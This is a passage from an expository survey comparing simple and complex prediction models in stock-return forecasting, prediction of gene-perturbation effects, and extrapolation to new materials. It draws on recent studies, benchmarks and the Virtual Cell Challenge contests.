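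Kelly and Malamud answered several critics in 2025. According to Nagel, one objection was that complexity loses its advantage if you average the forecasts from different random draws of the features before scoring them. Kelly and Malamud replied that an average of many small models is itself a complex model, which seems right. Guo and colleagues report that Kelly and Malamud also defended leaving out the intercept, because the average monthly return is only 0.007. They also report the pair's objection that Nagel built the momentum rule after seeing their results. Guo and colleagues respond that the regressions used rescaled returns, whose average is 0.16, and that the 12-month average is an old benchmark that explains the results as well as Nagel's rule does.

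Complexity may still bring a small gain. In the original version without an intercept, the complex strategy's abnormal return fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance ($t$-statistics of 1.8 to 1.9) after Guo and colleagues allowed for the 12-month average. But when they subtracted each feature's mean, which stopped the features from standing in for the missing intercept, the unpenalised model's Sharpe ratio dropped from 0.40 to 0.18.

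The dispute is mainly about predicting one market from a few months of data. Nagel grants that a model of thousands of individual shares may learn more from a short period, because each month supplies many observations. Afsharhajari and Li (2026) studied the case of individual shares in *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity*. They used 130 characteristics of US companies to generate up to 432 million candidate factors (portfolios whose holdings depend on the characteristics) and combined them using 180 months of data at a time. One version spread weight over all the factors, while the other minimised the sum of the absolute weights, which leaves at most 180 factors in use.

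The version that used every candidate factor did better with up to 180,000 candidates, but with 432 million the sparse version had the higher annual Sharpe ratio, 3.59 against 3.53. The difference is small, although the order also reversed with training periods of 12 and 60 months. The sparse model is simple only in the number of factors it uses. Describing which factors were selected takes about 4,100 bits, and the selection in Google Flu Trends also takes many bits to describe.

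### Three sources of error

The mathematical case for complexity assumes that the relation between predictors and returns stays the same, and Kelly and Malamud named structural breaks as a subject for further work. In *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied how a model's complexity should depend on the speed of change. Hand argued informally that drift removes the fine details on which complex models rely. Capponi and colleagues add a different mechanism, which is that complex models need older training data.

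Suppose that an analyst picks a family of models $\mathcal{F}$, such as all linear ones, and fits it to the last $k$ periods, which contain $n$ observations. Let $P_\tau$ be the joint distribution of predictors and returns in period $\tau$, and let $t$ be the period to be predicted. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and apart from constant factors, the expected squared error beyond the unavoidable noise is at most

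$$\underbrace{\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \mathcal{E}_t(f)}_{\text{misspecification}} + \underbrace{r_k(\mathcal{F}) + \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}_{\text{statistical uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\max_{t-k \le \tau < t} \mathrm{TV}(P_\tau, P_t)}_{\text{drift}}.$$

Misspecification is the error that even the best member of the family would make in period $t$. A richer family makes it smaller.

Statistical uncertainty is the error that comes from choosing a member of the family using limited data. The quantity $r_k(\mathcal{F})$ measures how well the family can fit pure noise in a sample of that size. For a linear model with $d$ inputs, it is at most proportional to $d/n$. For flexible families, it can shrink much more slowly as the sample grows.

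Drift depends on the total variation distance, $\mathrm{TV}$, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The bound uses the period in the training window that differs most from the present, so a longer window can raise the drift term but never lower it. The term covers both covariate shift and concept shift.

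If the market is stable, the third term is zero and the analyst should use all the available data. If the market is changing, a longer window lowers the second term but raises the third. A complex model has more uncertainty to reduce, so it needs a longer window, which includes older data. Capponi and colleagues also prove that no fitting method can avoid the error from drift in the worst case.

### A worked example

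Capponi and colleagues illustrate the bound with a single input $x$ between 0 and 1 and one observation per period. The true relation is a straight line plus a small wave,

$$f_t(x) = c_t x + a \sin(2\pi x),$$

and the slope $c_t$ changes by $\eta$ each period. A linear model can't represent the wave, so its misspecification is about $a^2$. Its uncertainty is about $1/k$, and the drift is about $k\eta$. The best window is then about $\eta^{-1/2}$ periods, which gives a bound of about $a^2 + \eta^{1/2}$. A flexible model that can represent any smooth curve has no misspecification, but its uncertainty is about $k^{-2/3}$. Its best window is about $\eta^{-3/5}$ periods, and its bound is about $\eta^{2/5}$.

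The table shows the results for a wave of height $a = 0.1$, with constant factors ignored.

| Drift per period | Linear: best window | Linear: bound | Flexible: best window | Flexible: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | **0.11** | 16 | 0.16 |
| 0.0000001 | 3,200 | 0.010 | 16,000 | **0.0016** |

When drift is fast, the linear model's bound is lower than the flexible model's, even though its form is wrong. Ignoring the wave adds only 0.01 to its bound. With a window of 10 periods, the linear model's uncertainty is 0.10 and the flexible model's is 0.22. The flexible model would need 32 periods to reduce its uncertainty to 0.10, and the longer window would raise the drift term from 0.10 to 0.32. When drift is very slow, both models can use thousands of periods, so uncertainty almost vanishes. The linear model then has the higher bound, because more data can't remove the 0.01 from ignoring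 the wave. The two bounds cross at a drift of about 0.00003 per period.

These are upper limits on the error, and a model with a higher limit need not have a higher error. The limits also overstate the effect of slow drift. If the slope is off by $k\eta$, the squared error grows roughly with $(k\eta)^2$, which is much smaller than $k\eta$ when the change is small. Adjusting the drift term to reflect this gives about 0.06 for the linear model and 0.10 for the flexible one in the first row, so the linear model still has the lower value.

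### Seventeen industries

Capponi and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in the daily returns of 17 US industry portfolios from 1990 to 2016, using 129 predictors. They compared a linear model and a random forest (an average of many decision trees), each fitted to the previous 64 months, with a second random forest fitted to all earlier data. For each year and industry, they calculated $R^2$, the proportion by which a model reduced squared error compared with always predicting zero.

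In the recessions of 1990, 2001 and 2007–2009, the linear model beat the forest trained on the full history in more than half of the industries. In several other years, including 1994, 1996 and 2003, the forest trained on 64 months beat the one trained on the full history in at least half of the industries.

Only the comparison between the linear model and the 64-month forest isolates the effect of complexity, because both use the same data. The comparison between the two forests isolates the effect of window length. Capponi and colleagues emphasise the linear model's lead over the full-history forest, but that comparison generally mixes the two effects. It therefore supports combining a simple model with a short window, but doesn't show how much each contributed.

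The 1990 recession is an exception. The data begin in September 1987, so until the end of 1992 the last 64 months were the full history. Both forests and the linear model therefore had the same training data in that recession, and the linear model's lead over the forest must be due to the kind of model, not the forest's use of older data. Statistical uncertainty is the more likely cause, because there were 129 predictors and less than three years of returns before the recession began.

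Since nobody knows the speed of drift in advance, Capponi and colleagues designed a procedure that chooses the model and its training window together. Every month, it fits linear models and random forests to windows of several lengths, from one month to the full history. It then compares the fitted models in pairs on days held out from fitting. For each pair, it chooses how far back to look for held-out days. A longer look-back gives a less noisy comparison, but the procedure shortens it if the results from longer and shorter look-backs differ by more than chance would explain.

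The table compares this procedure with three versions that use a fixed look-back. It gives the average $R^2$ across industries.

| Look-back for comparing models | 1990–2016 | 1990 recession | 2001 recession | 2007–2009 recession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen each time | **0.049** | **0.027** | **0.125** | **0.041** |
| 32 months | 0.022 | 0.009 | 0.096 | −0.001 |
| 128 months | 0.041 | −0.031 | 0.123 | 0.035 |
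| Full history | 0.043 | −0.031 | 0.117 | 0.039 |

The adaptive procedure's overall $R^2$ is 14% higher than that of the best fixed version. All four versions choose among the same combinations of model and training window, so this gain comes from adapting the look-back. The gain is clearest in the 1990 recession, which covers only five months of the data, and is very small in the other two recessions.

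The results also count against always trusting only recent data. The 32-month look-back was the worst of the four over the whole period, and a different fixed look-back was best in each recession. Capponi and colleagues suggest that returns in a crisis are so volatile that comparing models takes more data, and that an earlier crisis can resemble the present one more than the calm months just before it.

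The forecasts also did better than equal division. In tests by Capponi and colleagues, a portfolio that gave every industry the same weight but bet against those with a negative forecast had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.36, compared with 0.24 for holding all 17 industries equally. The fixed look-backs scored 0.35, so very little of the gain came from adapting the look-back. The portfolio also involves daily trading, for which Capponi and colleagues deducted only about 0.00016% of the value traded. At 0.04%, trading would cost about 0.13% of the portfolio's value each month, while equal division in their set-up involves no trading.

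## Cells with genes switched on or off

Cell biologists can predict the effect of changing two genes at once by adding the effects of changing each one alone. This rule has outperformed neural networks pretrained on millions of cells. Like equal division, it requires no estimates, which is part of why equal division did well against optimised portfolios.

A human cell has about 20,000 genes that carry instructions for proteins. Biologists measure how active a gene is, its expression, by counting the RNA copies the cell makes of it. With the gene-editing tool CRISPR, they can also switch a gene on or turn it down, which they call a perturbation, and then measure how the expression of thousands of other genes responds. The response gives clues to what the gene does and what a drug acting on it might do. But there are about 200 million possible pairs of genes to perturb, and responses differ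 between types of cell, so laboratories can test only a tiny share of the possibilities. Researchers therefore want models that predict the response to perturbations nobody has tried. Many of these are foundation models, which learn from the expression profiles of millions of unperturbed cells before researchers adapt them to perturbation data. Researchers hope that a pretrained model already contains information about which genes depend on one another.

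### Adding up two effects

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven deep-learning models in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. Five were foundation models (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE). The other two were CPA and GEARS, which uses a database of what genes do. The data came from an earlier experiment in which biologists switched on 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in K562 cells, a laboratory line of leukaemia cells. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues trained the models on all 100 single perturbations and 62 of the pairs, then tested them on the other 62 pairs. They repeated this with five random splits of the pairs. They calculated error as the distance between predicted and measured expression across the 1,000 most highly expressed genes.

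The additive rule predicts

$$\hat{y} = y_A + y_B - y_0,$$

where $y_A$ and $y_B$ are the expression levels measured with gene A or gene B switched on, and $y_0$ is the level in untreated cells, all on a logarithmic scale. Suppose some third gene has a level of 5.0 in untreated cells, 6.0 with A switched on and 5.5 with B switched on. The rule predicts 6.0 + 5.5 − 5.0 = 6.5 with both. If one step on the scale is a doubling, A doubles the third gene's expression, B raises it by 41%, and the two together should multiply it by 2.8.

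All seven models had substantially larger errors than this rule, including with other error measures and other selections of genes. Unlike in the flu comparison, the simple rule had no fresher data than the models, which had the same 100 single perturbations plus 62 pairs that the rule does not use. The rule has no fitted parameters, but its description is not short because it stores a measured profile for each of the 100 genes.

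Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' developers to check the code, because running a model incorrectly could make it look worse than it is. CPA's developers sent a correction, but it made CPA's results worse, so the published figures use the original code. The researchers capped fine-tuning at three days, which gave scFoundation only five passes through the data, and it might have done better with more.

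### Interactions between genes

Adding the effects works here, as it did with the coloured circles, because most of them don't interact. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues compared the measured level of each of the 1,000 genes with the additive prediction for each of the 124 pairs. They counted an interaction wherever the gap was larger than noise would explain, accepting that about 5% of those counted would be false alarms. They found 5,035 in 124,000 comparisons, or 4%.

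Most of these were buffering, meaning the joint effect was smaller than the sum. In the example above, the level would be 6.1 instead of 6.5. Buffering accounted for 2.3% of all comparisons. Another 0.6% were synergistic, with a joint effect larger than the sum, such as a level of 7.2. Two effects in the same direction never combined into one in the opposite direction. The remaining interactions involved genes that A and B pushed in different directions.

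To beat the additive rule, a model that departs from it therefore has to gain more on the 4% of comparisons with an interaction than it loses on the other 96%. But biologists may care most about the 4%, because in these cases two genes together do something that their separate effects don't reveal. The additive rule can't find these interactions because it always predicts that there are none.

The deep models can in principle find interactions, so Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested whether they do. They counted a predicted interaction whenever a model's prediction differed from the additive one by more than a threshold, and they tried every threshold. No model did better than a rule that always predicts no change from untreated cells. That rule finds some interactions by accident, because most real interactions are buffering. If the separate effects are +1.0 and +0.5, its prediction of zero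 is 1.5 below their sum, which counts as strong buffering.

The deep models also predicted mostly buffering. They rarely predicted synergy, and even more rarely predicted it correctly, partly because their predictions hardly depended on which genes had been switched on. For most measured genes, scGPT, UCE and scBERT gave the same prediction for every perturbation, and the predictions of GEARS and scFoundation varied much less than the measurements.

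### Genes never altered in training

The additive rule needs a measurement of each gene's separate effect. When nobody has perturbed a gene at all, the simplest baseline is the mean, which predicts the average expression profile across all training perturbations. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also built a linear model,

$$Y \approx G W P^{\top} + b,$$

where $Y$ holds the expression of every measured gene under every perturbation and $b$ is the mean baseline. Each measured gene has a row of ten numbers in $G$ that summarises how its expression varies across the training perturbations. Each perturbed gene has a row of ten numbers in $P$, and $W$ is a 10-by-10 table that links the two. For a gene that nobody perturbed in training, the model uses the gene's row from $G$ in place of the missing row in $P$. Two genes whose expression rises and falls together therefore get similar predicted effects.

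They compared these baselines with the deep models on three datasets in which CRISPR had turned genes down, two from K562 cells and one from RPE1, a line of retinal cells. No deep model consistently beat the mean or the linear model. They left out scFoundation because the data lacked most of the genes it requires, and CPA because it isn't designed for unseen genes.

To test whether pretraining had produced anything useful, they then gave the linear model the numbers that scGPT, scFoundation and GEARS use to represent genes. With these numbers, it did at least as well as scGPT and GEARS themselves. With those from scGPT and scFoundation, it also beat the mean, but it didn't consistently do better than when it used the ten numbers per gene that it gets from the training data alone.

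The only approach that consistently beat all the others was a linear model whose $P$ came from a different perturbation experiment. To predict responses in RPE1 cells, for example, it described each perturbation by its measured effects in K562 cells. Its success came more from this data than from its simplicity. The perturbed gene was new to the dataset being predicted, but the effects of turning it down had already been measured in another experiment. Pretraining on unperturbed cells can't supply that information, even with more cells.

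The study used four datasets in all, which Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues chose because the papers that introduced GEARS, scGPT and scFoundation had used them.

### Metrics that reward the average

Miller and colleagues objected in October 2025 that the usual metrics reward a model for predicting the average. If so, the mean baseline may score well more because of the metrics than because the models are weak.

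In *Systema*, Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025) scored CPA, GEARS and scGPT on ten datasets by the correlation between predicted and measured changes from untreated cells. For unseen single genes, predicting the average change beat all three models on every dataset. They attribute this to a response that perturbed cells often share, whichever gene was perturbed. In RPE1 cells, for instance, many perturbations make the chromosomes unstable, so the cells stop dividing. In that dataset, 46% of perturbed cells were in G1, the phase before DNA copying, compared with 25% of untreated cells. The choice of genes can also create a shared response. For the K562 gene pairs, biologists deliberately picked genes involved in cell growth and division.

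A made-up example with four measured genes shows the effect on the score. Every perturbation lowers the first two genes by 2 and raises the last two by 2, and one perturbation also has a small effect of its own.

| | Gene 1 | Gene 2 | Gene 3 | Gene 4 | Correlation with the measured change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured change | −1.5 | −2.5 | +2.5 | +1.5 | |
| Predicting only the common response | −2 | −2 | +2 | +2 | 0.97 |
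| Predicting only the specific effect | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.24 |

The prediction with a correlation of 0.97 is an average that is the same for every gene, so it contains no information about this perturbation. A biologist choosing which gene to test next can use only the prediction with a correlation of 0.24, which is exactly right about how this perturbation differs from the others.

When predictions are scored by squared error, noise adds to the average's advantage because of the usual trade-off between bias and variance. If the specific effects have variance $s^2$ around the average response and a model estimates them with error variance $v$, the model has a larger expected squared error than the average whenever $v > s^2$, even if its estimates contain real information. Shrinking the estimates toward the average would help, but the resulting predictions would be much like the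 average.

The obvious remedy is to remove the common response before scoring, for example by measuring changes from the average perturbed cell instead of the untreated one. A model that always predicts the average perturbed cell then predicts no change and gets no credit. Systema, a scoring framework based on this principle, scores the effects specific to each perturbation and checks whether a model's predictions reproduce the pattern of similarities and differences among perturbations. In *Virtual Cell Perturbation Metrics Reloaded*, Palla discusses Systema alongside the related idea of giving more weight in the score to genes that respond to a perturbation.

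Viñas Torné and colleagues tested models with better scoring and found no predictive ability that the usual metrics had missed. They conclude that predicting unseen perturbations is substantially harder than those metrics suggest, though some methods could partly recover the effects of perturbing groups of genes with related functions. The objection also doesn't apply to the additive rule, which makes a different prediction for each pair of genes and so doesn't benefit from a score that favours the average.

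Other metrics instead make the deep models look more accurate than they are. *The Delta Gap* (Gao, 2026) tested GEARS on 509 unseen perturbations of K562 cells and found a correlation of 0.977 between predicted and measured expression. Most genes hardly respond to any given perturbation, so a model can score this high by predicting the expression of untreated cells. When only the changes in expression were compared, GEARS scored 0.076, while predicting the average change scored 0.267. Gao then retrained GEARS to predict the changes directly, which raised its score to 0.179, still below that of the average change. The paper assigns another well-known dataset to the wrong cell line, which is a reason for caution about its details, but its ranking agrees with that of Viñas Torné and colleagues.

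### The first Virtual Cell Challenge

In 2025 the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation in California, turned the problem into a public contest. As Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* describes, its scientists turned down 300 genes in human embryonic stem cells, released some of the results for training and kept the rest for testing. More than 300 teams made final submissions. The contest used three scores:

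- The discrimination score measured whether each prediction was closer to the response it was meant to predict than to the responses to other perturbations.
- The differential expression score measured whether a model picked out the genes whose expression significantly rose or fell.
- The mean absolute error measured how far off the predictions were across all genes.

Almost all models had a larger absolute error than a baseline that predicts the average. The rules didn't penalise results below the baseline, so the leading teams gave up on absolute error and concentrated on the other two scores. Teams could raise the discrimination score by exaggerating the size of every predicted change. *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025) reports that some participants found that simple transformations of random data could outscore the best models.

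The winning team, from the Chinese company BioMap, reported that "purely AI-based approaches did not consistently outperform statistical baselines". It therefore also gave its pretrained network two simple statistics for each gene, its mean expression and how often it had responded significantly in the training data. The third-placed team used a statistical method that averages responses measured in other cell lines, giving more weight to similar lines. Turbine reports in *How did we get a regression model to the top* that a regression model also ranked near the top. Arc Institute concludes that hybrids of deep learning and statistical features outperformed pure neural networks.

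One result, however, favours complex predictors. During the contest, the organisers added a prize for the best average rank across seven metrics, which was harder to win by exploiting any one metric. A generative neural network from the company Altos Labs, pretrained on about 7 million cells, won it. Only the 50 final entries with the highest scores on the original metrics were eligible, so this doesn't show how the network would have ranked against a simple statistical method that had scored badly on those metrics.

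### Six cell lines nobody had seen perturbed

The second contest tested a harder kind of generalisation. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) announced six cell lines from different tissues, three for the public leaderboard and three for the final test. Teams received the expression profiles of untreated cells and a list of genes to turn down, but no perturbation data from any of the six lines, though they could train on any other data. The final ranking combined six metrics.

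A new cell line can cause covariate shift because its untreated state is an unusual input. It can also cause concept shift, because turning down the same gene can have a different effect for reasons that aren't visible in the untreated expression profile.

DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, notes that public data from K562 cells already covered 277 of the 300 genes in the final test, and data from two other lines covered 298. The top five teams all started from measured responses to the same perturbation in other cells and adjusted them to the new line. The best linear model of Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues did something similar.

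The sequencing company Illumina won with a score of 0.440. It combined past experiments by meta-analysis, a statistical method that gives more weight to more reliable results. Illumina (2026) credits its Billion Cell Atlas, a collection of perturbation experiments that DeepTech says covers more than 200 cell lines. Two independent researchers, competing as FlowState, came second with 0.335. They used no pretrained model or private data, but converted 222 public datasets from 128 studies to a common format. Xaira Therapeutics came third with 0.326. It had a foundation model trained on more than 37 million cells, but still combined the model's output with measured responses and a statistical correction. Illumina's large lead is probably due in large part to its data, but the contest results don't show how much came from the data and how much from the method.

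The organisers' analysis found that the leading models transferred what cells have in common but missed many of their differences. For the same perturbation in different cell lines, the responses predicted by the ten best models on the leaderboard had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, while the measured responses had a similarity of only 0.55. Measurement noise probably accounts for part of that gap. The models also predicted too many affected genes. A typical perturbation significantly changed 22 to 44 genes, but Illumina's model predicted a median of about 500.

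In the final test, the models did noticeably worse on U-87MG, a brain-tumour line in which a typical perturbation affected 102 genes, compared with 25 and 32 in the other two lines. David Burke, an adviser to the Arc Institute, said at the award ceremony that models don't yet add much information to a direct measurement in another cell line. Using that measurement as the prediction is like using last week's number to forecast flu.

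### Linear models for new cell lines

Sharma and Zelezniak (2026), in *How Far Can Linear Go?*, published in November, studied how much a linear model can do with measurements from other lines. Their model, BiPert, predicts the change in expression when gene $p$ is turned down in cell line $\ell$ as

$$y_{p,\ell} \approx V_\ell\, U_p.$$

$U_p$ is a short list of numbers that describes the perturbation and is the same in every line. BiPert calculates it from lines in which biologists have already measured the perturbation. $V_\ell$ is a table that converts those numbers into changes in line $\ell$. Fitting $V_\ell$ requires the responses to some other perturbations in the new line, so BiPert's task is easier than the one in the 2026 contest.

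Across four cell lines, BiPert's predictions had an average correlation of 0.47 with the measured changes. It beat an earlier linear method, which scored 0.38, and State, a transformer the Arc Institute designed for transfer between cell types. TabICL, a pretrained model for tabular data, scored 0.48 using outside information about genes, such as protein sequences and published text. On a harder pair of cell lines, BiPert and TabICL scored about the same, at 0.25 and 0.24.

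A linear model can still be too complex for its data. Sharma and Zelezniak also built BiPert-FS, a smaller version of BiPert. It starts from the average response to the same perturbation in the other cell lines and fits a correction with 930 parameters, whereas BiPert's table has 60,000 entries in this comparison. The figures are correlations with the measured changes.

| Perturbations measured in the new line | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
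|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the other lines | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0.320 |
| BiPert-FS | **0.355** | **0.361** | 0.362 | 0.366 |
| BiPert | 0.332 | 0.351 | **0.369** | **0.395** |

The smaller model performs better with 10 measurements and the larger one with 100. Between 10 and 100, the differences are within the variation between random splits.

Sharma and Zelezniak also tested the reverse task, which was to identify the gene that was turned down from the expression profile of the perturbed cells. For each training cell line, their linear method subtracts the response common to all perturbations. It then averages what remains across lines to get one reference profile per gene. To identify the gene in new cells, it looks for the best-matching profile and checks whether the candidate gene's own expression has dropped. They compared this method with ExPert, a neural network, on the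 test cells that ExPert's developers chose. The table gives the share of cases in which the right gene was among the top 10 of 1,157 candidates.

| What was new in the test | Neural network | Linear method |
|---|---|---|
| The cell line | 0.43 | **0.54** |
| The person who donated the cells | 0.26 | **0.38** |
| Only the condition of the cells, with the same donor in training | **0.75** | 0.44 |

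The neural network scored slightly higher than the linear method on average across all the tests, at 0.48 against 0.45. It did much better on cells from a donor it had trained on, but much worse when the donor or the cell line was new. This fits Hand's argument about fine details, since details that identify genes well in one donor's cells need not carry over to another's. The linear method also had access to more genes, because the network reads a fixed panel of 3,096. Sharma and Zelezniak checked this on four cell lines and found that their linear method still led, by 0.80 to 0.74, for perturbed genes inside the panel.

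### A pretrained model that beats the average

A much larger model passed the mean baseline on 1 December 2026. In *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*, Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2026) describe a language model from Google DeepMind and its collaborators that learned from more than 564 million single-cell profiles. They fine-tuned it on 15,905 perturbations in 235 cell lines, including drugs, immune signals and changes to genes. They then compared it with eight other methods in 32 settings where the perturbation, the cells or both were new. Because repeated experiments never agree perfectly, they expressed each score as a percentage of the highest score the noise allows. CellGemma reached 49%, the mean baseline 33%, and the best published model of similar breadth 31%.

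CellGemma takes the success of the simple baseline into account by predicting only how each response deviates from the average, rather than predicting expression from scratch. This lets training focus on the effects that differ between perturbations and cells. CellGemma also had far more perturbation data than the models in the 2025 benchmark, which had at most 162 perturbations in the two-gene test. The eight competing methods do not include the additive rule, so the comparison doesn't show whether CellGemma predicts the effects of gene pairs better than a simple sum.

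Wang and colleagues also used the model to screen 15,000 compounds for ones that would make thyroid cancer cells display more GPNMB, a protein that engineered immune cells can target. The compounds they then tested in the laboratory were all absent from the training data. Some increased the protein and helped the immune cells kill the cancer cells, although the effects varied between cell lines. The researchers could not have made this selection using the average response, because it ranks all new compounds equally.

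## Materials unlike those in the training set

Engineers looking for better batteries or alloys want predictions about materials that nobody has made yet, and the most useful of these materials may be very different from any known one. A model's predictions for such materials depend largely on how it extrapolates beyond its training data.

### Trees, lines and networks outside their data

Suppose $y = 2x$ and the training inputs run from 0 to 10. A decision tree sorts the training cases into groups with yes-or-no questions, such as whether $x$ is above 9. As *A new mixture model for spatiotemporal exceedances with flexible tail dependence* (2026) explains, the tree's prediction for a new case is the average outcome of the training cases in its group. For $x = 20$, the tree uses the group with the highest inputs and predicts slightly less than 20, while a fitted line predicts 40. The line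 is right if the relation continues, but the tree is closer if the true curve levels off at 20. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, so it can't predict an outcome higher than any in its training data, such as a record high temperature.

Neither model's output shows when a material is unlike those in its training data. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) describes ordinary trees' predictions as flat outside the training data and linear models as overconfident there, and proposes trees whose uncertainty estimates grow outside the data.

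Many neural networks make straight-line predictions outside their training data. Their hidden units are often ReLUs, which output zero until their input passes a threshold and then rise in a straight line. The network's output is therefore made of straight pieces and stays straight after the last bend. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that the output becomes straight almost immediately outside the training data. They also proved that the predictions of very wide networks with one hidden layer approach a straight line in every direction from the origin.

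Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained networks on $y = x^2$ for inputs between −3 and 3. The curve has a slope of 6 at $x = 3$, so a ReLU network that has learned this slope continues roughly as $6x - 9$ and predicts about 27 instead of 36 at $x = 6$. A network of sigmoid units, which level off for large positive and negative inputs, flattened out at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A network of GELUs, a smooth variant of ReLUs common in transformers, also continued in straight lines and predicted about 1,100 instead of 40,000 at $x = 200$.

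Outside its training data, a large network can thus be as simple as a line, and it is right if the true relation is also linear there. Xu and colleagues found that ReLU networks extrapolated linear relations well when the training data covered all directions, but much worse when one input never varied or some inputs were always negative. When a network has many inputs, its predictions can instead drift toward a constant. Rocha and colleagues cite experiments on eight shifted datasets in which this constant was close to the best single guess for the training data.

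### Leaving out whole clusters

A random test set contains materials similar to those in the training set. Leave-one-cluster-out testing avoids this by grouping cases with similar inputs and keeping whole groups out of training. Muckley, Saal and colleagues (2022) used both kinds of test on nine datasets in *Interpretable models for extrapolation in scientific machine learning*. Six datasets were about materials or molecules, with outcomes such as melting temperature and concrete strength. The other three were about fish weight, abalone age and aircraft wing noise.

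They compared a straight line fitted to a single feature with random forests and neural networks that used all the original inputs. The table gives the median error divided by the standard deviation of the test outcomes. Always guessing the average test outcome would score 1.

| | Random splits | Whole clusters left out |
|---|---|---|
| Line in one feature | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Forests and networks | 0.33 | 0.77 |
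| Share of comparisons the line won | 13% | 40% |

On random splits, the line's error was twice that of the complex models, but on new clusters it was only about 5% higher. The gap narrowed mainly because the complex models' error more than doubled. Neither approach predicted new clusters well, with errors of about 0.8.

The line also had an advantage. For every split, Muckley and colleagues set aside a third group of cases just for choosing its feature. They made 500,000 candidates by multiplying two to five inputs, each raised to a power or converted to a logarithm, and kept the candidate with the strongest correlation with the outcome in that group. One feature for concrete strength was

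$$\frac{\text{cement}^{1/2} \cdot \text{age}^{1/4}}{\text{fine aggregate}^{1/2} \cdot \text{water}^{3/2}}.$$

In the cluster tests, this third group consisted of whole clusters outside the training set. The chosen feature had therefore already worked on unfamiliar cases, while the forests and networks had learned nothing from them. Choosing a feature this way is a little like searching for rules that hold in every environment. It also adds little to the line's description, since picking one candidate out of 500,000 takes about 19 bits, far fewer than picking Google's flu queries. When Muckley and colleagues gave the complex models the same feature, the models' predictions for new clusters improved or stayed the same in most cases.

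The forests and networks also ran on their software's default settings. Muckley and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that tuning often improves interpolation, possibly at the expense of extrapolation. But the default network makes at most 200 passes through the data, which may be too few for a dataset of 158 fish. Although the comparison probably favoured the linear model, the complex models won 60% of the cluster tests.

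The line won almost every cluster test for fish weight and for the heat capacity of molecules. In both datasets, the search had found features very closely related to the outcome, with squared correlations of up to 0.98 and 0.87 respectively. A fish's weight is close to a product of powers of its measurements, so a line fitted to such a product can also accurately predict the weight of fish heavier than any in training, which a forest can't do.

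Linear models can also fail badly on a new group. *Constructing and explaining machine learning models for chemistry* (2025) trained models on boron compounds with one type of molecular core and tested them on compounds with another. Three standard linear methods had mean errors of 164 to 227, compared with 71 for a random forest, 54 for a fourth linear model and 24 for a small neural network. The three standard methods' predictions rose with the true values at nearly the same rate as the network's but were far too high throughout, so a few measurements from the new group could probably have corrected most of the error.

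### Seven hundred tests, most of them easy

In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) asked whether materials that look new to a chemist are also new to a model. They set up more than 700 tests using three databases of computed materials. Each test left out of the training data every material with a certain element, with any element from a certain row or column of the periodic table, or with one of three kinds of crystal symmetry. The models mainly predicted formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements, in electronvolts per atom (eV/atom). The five models were a random forest, boosted trees, a neural network using electron densities, a graph network called ALIGNN that represents a crystal as linked atoms, and a language model that reads descriptions of crystals.

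Most of the tests were easy. On one database, ALIGNN explained more than 95% of the variation in formation energy in 85% of the tests that left an element out of the training data, and the boosted trees did so in 68%.

To find out why, Li and colleagues checked whether the test materials really lay outside the training data. ALIGNN converts each material into a long list of numbers before making its prediction. Li and colleagues compressed these lists into points on a two-dimensional map and estimated the density of training materials around each test material. If the density was below a fixed threshold, they counted the test material as outside the training region. For the tree models, they made the map from the input features instead.

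| Materials left out of training | Share inside the training region |
|---|---|
| Any element from the fifth row of the periodic table | 93% |
| Five or more different elements | 92% |
| Magnesium | 76% |
| Oxygen | 13% |
| Hydrogen | 13% |

By this measure, success on materials with five or more elements is mostly interpolation, though earlier researchers had presented it as an emergent ability of large networks. Accuracy also differed within a single test, where ALIGNN explained more than 90% of the variation for oxygen compounds inside the region covered by the training data and almost none for those outside it.

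The method needs no measured outcomes for the test materials, so a user could apply it before relying on a prediction. But the threshold has to be chosen, a two-dimensional map can distort distances, and ALIGNN's map depends on what the network has learned. Predictions for some materials in dense areas still had large errors, so the map is better for sorting groups of materials than individual ones.

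More training data improved predictions only for materials inside the region it covered. For materials with five or more elements, ALIGNN's error kept falling as the training set grew. For fluorine compounds, which lay mostly outside that region, the error was higher after training on 100,000 materials than on 100. For hydrogen compounds in the largest database, the error rose fivefold as the training set grew from 10,000 materials to a million. The errors centred on zero with the smaller set, but with the larger one the network consistently overestimated the energy. Longer training also brought little benefit or made predictions worse.

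Li and colleagues did not find the cause. One possibility is an effect that Marty and colleagues produced with watermarks, where more data led networks to learn rules that were more accurate in training but less robust elsewhere.

The simpler models did comparatively well in only some of these tests. On random splits of one database, the random forest had the largest error of the five models, 0.090 eV/atom against ALIGNN's 0.033. But it came first or second when hydrogen, fluorine or oxygen was missing from the training data, although even the top-ranked model can predict poorly in those tests. When a type of crystal symmetry was missing, the ranking was almost the same as on random splits, and ALIGNN was best.

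The language model performed worst in most tests where an element was left out of the training data. A likely reason is that it treats element symbols as unrelated words, while the other models describe elements by properties they share. If no training compound contains fluorine, its symbol gives a model no information, but a model can still use fluorine's position in the periodic table.

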